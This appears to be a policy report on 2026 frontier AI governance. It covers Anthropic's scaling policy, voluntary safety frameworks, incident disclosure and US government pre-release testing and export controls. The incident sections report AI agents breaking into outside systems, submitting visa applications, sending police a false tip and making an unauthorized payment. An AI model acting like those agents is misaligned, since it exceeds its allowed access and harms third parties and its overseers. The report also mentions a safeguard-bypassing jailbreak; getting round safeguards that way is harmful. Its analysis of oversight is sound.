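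| Adding safeguards | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the work | Check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures |
| Releasing a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve the risk report if it relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose | Nothing |
| Revising the policy | The same people as for a threshold | Read the new version and a log of changes |

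Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI has a similar arrangement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### One model's path: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much judgment these steps involve. The difficult threshold was the one for automated research. Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

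Doubling the rate here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Deciding whether this has happened requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic already found this threshold hard to judge in February, when it concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold as then defined. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

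In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR reviewed this part of the report with access to a private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

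On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first was about one model, while the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

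Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news appeared in a securities filing, where a company can be sued for leaving out something important. Outsiders can't properly assess the decision because Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts behind it confidential.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans under the policy to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research and have an outside expert review its risk reports. The policy does not ban new releases at that point. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. For example, it says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive could not use the company's models to cause a catastrophe, though Anthropic does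 not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

On November 30 Anthropic went further than this plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation and described steps the company was already taking voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

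A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when leading American developers are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart". It is probably the best recent evidence that a company will slow down without a legal order. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

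A company may promise much less for itself than it proposes for all developers. In the same essay, Amodei says developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise did not depend on what anyone else did. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the commitment, but many people took it as a promise to pause if necessary.

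Version 3.0 replaced it with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. The company also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. On security, it referred to a report by the research organization RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

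Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing models that can automate research, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that they are safe. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will hold back until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the change and said "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it." Its policy now states explicitly that it can still pause in such a race, but it hasn't promised to.

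In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. They welcomed the new risk reports but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Some competitors had already added similar conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the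 same. Meta's framework, published that month, counts a model as dangerous only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from another developer could make Meta's acceptable.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the commitments the companies signed in Seoul. Each company promised not to release a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. Because each company sets its own threshold, it can avoid openly breaking this promise by raising the threshold.

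Companies have also added and removed dangers from the lists their rules cover. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework, on the grounds that other policies could deal with it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list and began to address models that might resist being shut down. xAI's August 2025 framework had unusually concrete targets, such as having its model answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions on subjects like biological weapons. Compliance with that target is easy to check, but the test measures whether a model refuses to help, and someone who steals the model's weights can remove the refusals.

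Anthropic has revised its policy most often, with five versions between late February and early July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Trust had not used that power by the time of the August report.

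Other changes made a threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may be true, since a world-class specialist is harder to find than general help. But in August the company reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help and still did not meet the new threshold. The old wording might have required stronger safeguards for those models.

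In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing made the tests worse. The lapse was trivial and the explanation reasonable, and a regulator might have agreed to the same change. Under self-policing, however, Anthropic could decide for itself to extend a deadline it had missed.

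### The case for voluntary rules

The best argument for these rules is that they were in place before any American law covered frontier models. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, most of those models could do little more than chat. The first legislators to regulate them had working examples to study. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers all call for documents much like the ones some companies were already writing. Anthropic counts this as one of its policy's successes.

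Lawmakers copied the idea of company safety frameworks and gave some of them legal force, but not necessarily the most ambitious ones. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the more demanding promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* probably remain voluntary. SB 53's ban on materially false statements may still give those promises some legal weight.

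Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. Anthropic added a threshold for AI-assisted AI research in October 2024, two years before the subject became urgent, and has corrected its definition several times as staff and readers found problems. A statute that fixed the 2024 definition would now measure the wrong thing. The same freedom let the company loosen its weapons threshold, so the value of changing rules quickly depends on who is changing them and why.

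There is some evidence that frameworks change what companies do internally. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, which it put into use in May 2025, and that some other companies then built similar ones. Anthropic also sets itself public goals with deadlines. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program combined. Anthropic, which both wrote the goal and judged the result, declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early.

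Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible for practices that employees can see and care about. It is less likely to work for protecting model weights, where even outside specialists can't tell which companies are doing well.

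Voluntary disclosure can also produce unwelcome findings. In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, and still gave it access for the next one.

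The August report was franker about the company's own failures. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor conversations had run without the bioweapon filters. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because outsiders would probably never have learned of the gap otherwise. But this also means that only Anthropic was in a position to catch the mistake during those eleven months.

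Most of this favorable evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and largely from its own account. Anthropic doesn't regard voluntary rules as sufficient. The company writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. In November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits.

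## Incident reporting: who is told, and when

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organizations' computer systems, filed forms on government websites and took other actions nobody had asked for. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a long task by itself.) Most of these incidents happened during training or testing. The public usually hears about such an incident only after someone at the company has noticed it, colleagues have taken it seriously, and managers have decided whom to tell. No federal law clearly requires companies to report these incidents, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). State reporting deadlines apply only to "critical safety incidents", and no break-in so far has clearly met that definition.

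| Case | Happened | Company found it | Affected organization told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic model submits US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
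| Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

### Noticing the incident

The Medicare breach is the best documented case, because in November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to early on June 19, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The company's security team searched back through billions of old training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened.

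Most of OpenAI's other cases followed the same pattern. By October 16 the company had published 19 of them on a page for agent misbehavior. Most dated from May or June, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent made an unauthorized payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and OpenAI found it in September.

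Anthropic also had trouble finding its own incidents. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed on July 30 three cases in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they revealed a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A few weeks later it discovered the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less severe.

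Most of the delay in these cases was in detecting the incidents, but reporting deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have saved perhaps a week or two of the more than two months' delay in the Philadelphia case. Shortening the rest would require rules on what companies must log and how soon they must search the logs. OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, and this seems to have helped, since an incident from October 6 was on its public page by October 16.

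### Raising the alarm inside the company

On September 16, OpenAI announced a procedure for internal reports. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Thirteen days later the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story broke during a keynote by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If the report is right, an employee's last appeal under the new procedure may go to some of the people who dismissed the warnings.

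OpenAI had already offered an explanation through Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, who told Axios that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. That is compatible with the Times report, but if the warnings concerned the same weaknesses, some staff had been less surprised than their managers.

### Telling the victim

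After documenting the breach, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. On September 10 it emailed an inbox that the agency keeps for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the roughly three-month delay, and the Australian bureaucracy for the rest.

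Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). On September 28, the company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it should have responded better. It named four agencies whose systems the models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, and the company conceded that it had botched the matter.

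OpenAI says it delayed because it was waiting to finish its internal investigation, and it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Companies have some reason to wait before publishing, since an early announcement could point attackers to a hole that the victim hasn't fixed. But that is a reason to tell the victim privately and quickly, because the victim has to fix the hole.

Anthropic moved faster once it knew about the visa applications. It found them in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. None of the 20 applications were processed, and the department said nobody had compromised its systems. The Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip about an unsolved murder, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that time had passed before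 Anthropic noticed the tip.

Existing law offers victims little help. State data-breach laws mostly protect personal data, and most of the reported attacks exposed none. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta argue that it is hard to identify such a person when an AI system acts by itself.

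### Telling the government

Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

Its first case came five days later, when Anthropic told the force about its models' use of government websites. The force responded with a statement to the whole industry, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The force's leaders wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They said the process "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation".

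The statement does not establish a legal duty, although the Axios headline uses the word "mandate". It cites no statute, sets no deadline in days and names no penalty. The closest it comes to a legal basis is a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, which appears to be the voluntary Accord. The force addressed all AI companies, but those that hadn't signed had made no promise it could invoke.

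The government's next steps also suggest a demand rather than a duty. The force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael took on the job of building a reporting system to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

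A company would still be unwise to ignore the force. Ferguson's commission can pursue businesses for deceptive claims, Michael's department buys AI, and the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. But this pressure comes from the officials' other powers, and a company can't look up in advance what it must report or what will happen if it doesn't.

On October 16 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that come closer to a usable standard. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also want reports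 of near misses, and they advise companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system.

The visa applications would probably count as a control incident under the broader, voluntary definition, but they would not come close to the injury or catastrophic danger that state laws generally require. The binding definitions leave out nearly all of the incidents in 2026. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even OpenAI's most serious case, a July break-in at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, fell below the state's threshold.

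OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union's AI Office. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, although lawyers dispute whether the breach qualified. The office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. American officials have no comparable general power to demand a better report when one is insufficient.

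Mandatory reporting also has a drawback. A candid report may explain what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. The force seems to have reached a similar view by mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news post that relies on an unnamed official, reports that the force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report voluntarily. If that account is accurate, the force was trying to encourage voluntary reporting five weeks after reporting was described as "not optional" in October.

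### Going public

Companies have the most freedom in deciding whether and when to tell the public about an incident. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

OpenAI's September procedure sets publication deadlines for only some cases. The company will publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties, have no fixed deadline. A breach like that of the Medicare portal, where outsiders have the most need to know, would probably fall into this group. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates, but it hasn't promised to.

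Anthropic published its account of the visa and Philadelphia cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on the day of the force's statement. It withheld the names of the organizations involved, which included federal, state and local agencies, because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The force had demanded full transparency to the public that day, so officials evidently disagreed about how much the public should be told.

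### Employees who speak up

When a company decides not to report something, its employees may be the only people who can. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

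The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect secrets such as its model weights, and a safety researcher can mishandle confidential material like anyone else. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, they could make other employees less willing to talk to outside investigators, who would then learn less. One such investigator, METR, had recently examined the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission.

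The law only partly protects whistleblowers at AI companies. General whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, so they do little for someone who reports a dangerous practice that no law forbids. California's SB 53 goes further for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting that they reasonably believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what they report.

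However, this protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who have the power to address the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators or journalists. If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected his conversations with METR. Federal law has no equivalent written for AI developers.

### Is this self-policing at work?

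The disclosures are partly a success for self-policing. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of its portal before OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI and Anthropic found these cases by searching very large numbers of records, and published facts that embarrassed them. Chen said that OpenAI was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards, and that it hoped to inform future ones.

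OpenAI set up its disclosure page after the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic made its first disclosure at the end of that month. By then, several of the incidents were weeks or months old, and the companies' ordinary monitoring had missed them. The companies had failed at the most basic task of self-policing, which is knowing what their own models are doing. They have since been open about incidents, but they started when the public was already paying attention, and nobody can be sure they will continue once that attention fades.

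The published record is also a poor guide to the industry, because most of the cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers' agents may behave better, or those developers may not have looked as hard. Voluntary reporting makes the companies that report look worst, which gives the others a reason not to report.

A reporting law alone would not have prevented the break-ins. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty testing environments that companies could have avoided by following years-old cybersecurity standards, and suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. GovAI is more concerned with what happens after a report. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach and similar cases produced concrete safety lessons, but they were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered.

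## Government testing and control of releases in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to regulating AI companies. By July its officials had caused Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of its newest models. Congress passed no new law in the meantime. The officials relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order and export controls, and kept much of what they did secret.

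### Testing by agreement

CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and on May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate a company's models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. Developers often give testers a version with weaker safeguards or none, which shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can do some of the work in classified facilities.

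CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the 2025 action plan. The announced aims are to give officials a clear picture of what models can do and to encourage "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no power to delay a release, so a company that disliked a test result could presumably release its model anyway.

### From Mythos to an executive order

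Anthropic's Mythos made that arrangement look inadequate. In early April, according to Tom's Hardware, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected institutions so that they could prepare for a general release. Anthropic made this decision itself, and the next developer with a similar model might have decided differently.

By May 4, officials were considering having companies release frontier models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, quoted on the blog stephenvantran (2026). That would have meant licensing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited top AI executives to see Trump sign an order later that month, then abruptly postponed the signing. Officials were still fighting over how restrictive the program should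 be and whether to make it mandatory.

Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft on June 2. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders got it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who had to take part in the discussions.

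### What the June order sets up

Trump's order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework. The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI had done 40 evaluations. It did require the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

Under the White House order, the NSA director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" using a benchmark of standard hacking tasks and a threshold that the agencies set. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

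A developer that thinks its model may qualify can ask whether it does. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. The partners get early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their own weaknesses. For example, a developer that wanted hospitals and banks to have its model on September 1 could give the government access on August 2 at the earliest. The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' access, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. It sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait.

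The order doesn't specify what happens if officials object to what they find. It sets no standard a model must meet before release and no penalty for a developer that doesn't participate.

Under section 3(c), the section on frontier models can't be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't base a license on that section, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a company whose 30 days stretched to 60 could complain but couldn't sue under the order.

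### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with built-in safeguards, a week after Trump signed the order. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards in the weeks before the release.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

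According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter came after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it examined a report that it believed was the basis for the letter and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over flaws of this size would stop nearly all new releases.

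Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but outsiders could not check its claim against the government's because the Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its evidence.

Commerce often sends such "is-informed" letters, which privately tell an exporter that it needs a license for a particular sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how Commerce regularly uses them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers also doubted its legal basis. Commerce cited a 2018 statute on controlling emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it had advised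 companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce then began easing the restrictions, and on June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick attributed the decision to a fresh evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government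 standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware, citing an unnamed source, reported that officials had warned OpenAI not to release it without approval.

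OpenAI complied on June 26, and about 20 companies got the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the restriction as a short-term step taken at the government's request and says such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The company thought the restriction also kept the models from people who would use them for defense. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the three models, didn't reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch, so the government was more cautious in this case than the company's rules required.

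The government cleared OpenAI to release the models on July 7, and the public got them two days later, 13 days after the limited preview began. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told CNBC he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that OpenAI made many changes during the talks. If those changes improved the models' safeguards, the delay provided some protection, but there is no public list of the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much.

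### A framework for invited companies

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House officials presented it on August 4 to those three companies and a few others, including Meta and Nvidia, and said they wouldn't publish it. Axios later reported that attendees couldn't scan or photograph the final copy, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

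The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended or heard from those who did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't share, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies share the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The developer's employees get only limited access during the 30 days.

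That last rule could matter because an unreleased model can do harm inside the company that built it. But officials asked for models as close to release as possible. By then, a model has finished most of its training and internal testing, the stages when most of the break-ins of 2026 happened.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they were considering including them. The exemption is odd from a security point of view, because a check before release would be more useful for open models. A company can switch off a closed model after release, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. The exemption may also hurt the companies that release open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some feared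 customers would prefer closed models with an implied government seal of approval.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy, saying that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The White House told companies in August that it would hold a public event promoting the framework. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released the text.

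### Releases since the summer

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the new process in August and September. In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it voluntarily slowed development until it had better safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the critical level, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

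The long announcement of September 1 doesn't mention a government review, but Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that there had been one. He stressed that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers due to follow within days, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. So a more dangerous model than GPT-5.6 reached the public with less visible friction. Perhaps OpenAI had learned to settle the government's concerns in advance, or officials trusted safeguards that had already delayed OpenAI by weeks.

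As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the controls on Anthropic's models have ended. The June order still invites developers of the best closed models to show them to the government before release. No published federal rule requires anyone to announce a review, its result or any changes officials requested, so outsiders can't readily tell whether later releases, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November, went through the same process as Astra.

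The arrangement is also still changing. The Super Intelligence Force is due to settle the government's approach by February, and Reuters has reported that officials from CAISI are to move to the White House. The administration is again stressing self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading companies as a path toward a self-regulatory standard, but notes that it leaves other questions open.

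### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step by the administration amounts to a licensing system. But he argues that it has built one without admitting it, because together the steps let the president determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He considers the program "voluntary" only in name, because the export controls on Anthropic act as a threat to other developers. OpenAI saw what had happened to its rival and did as officials asked.

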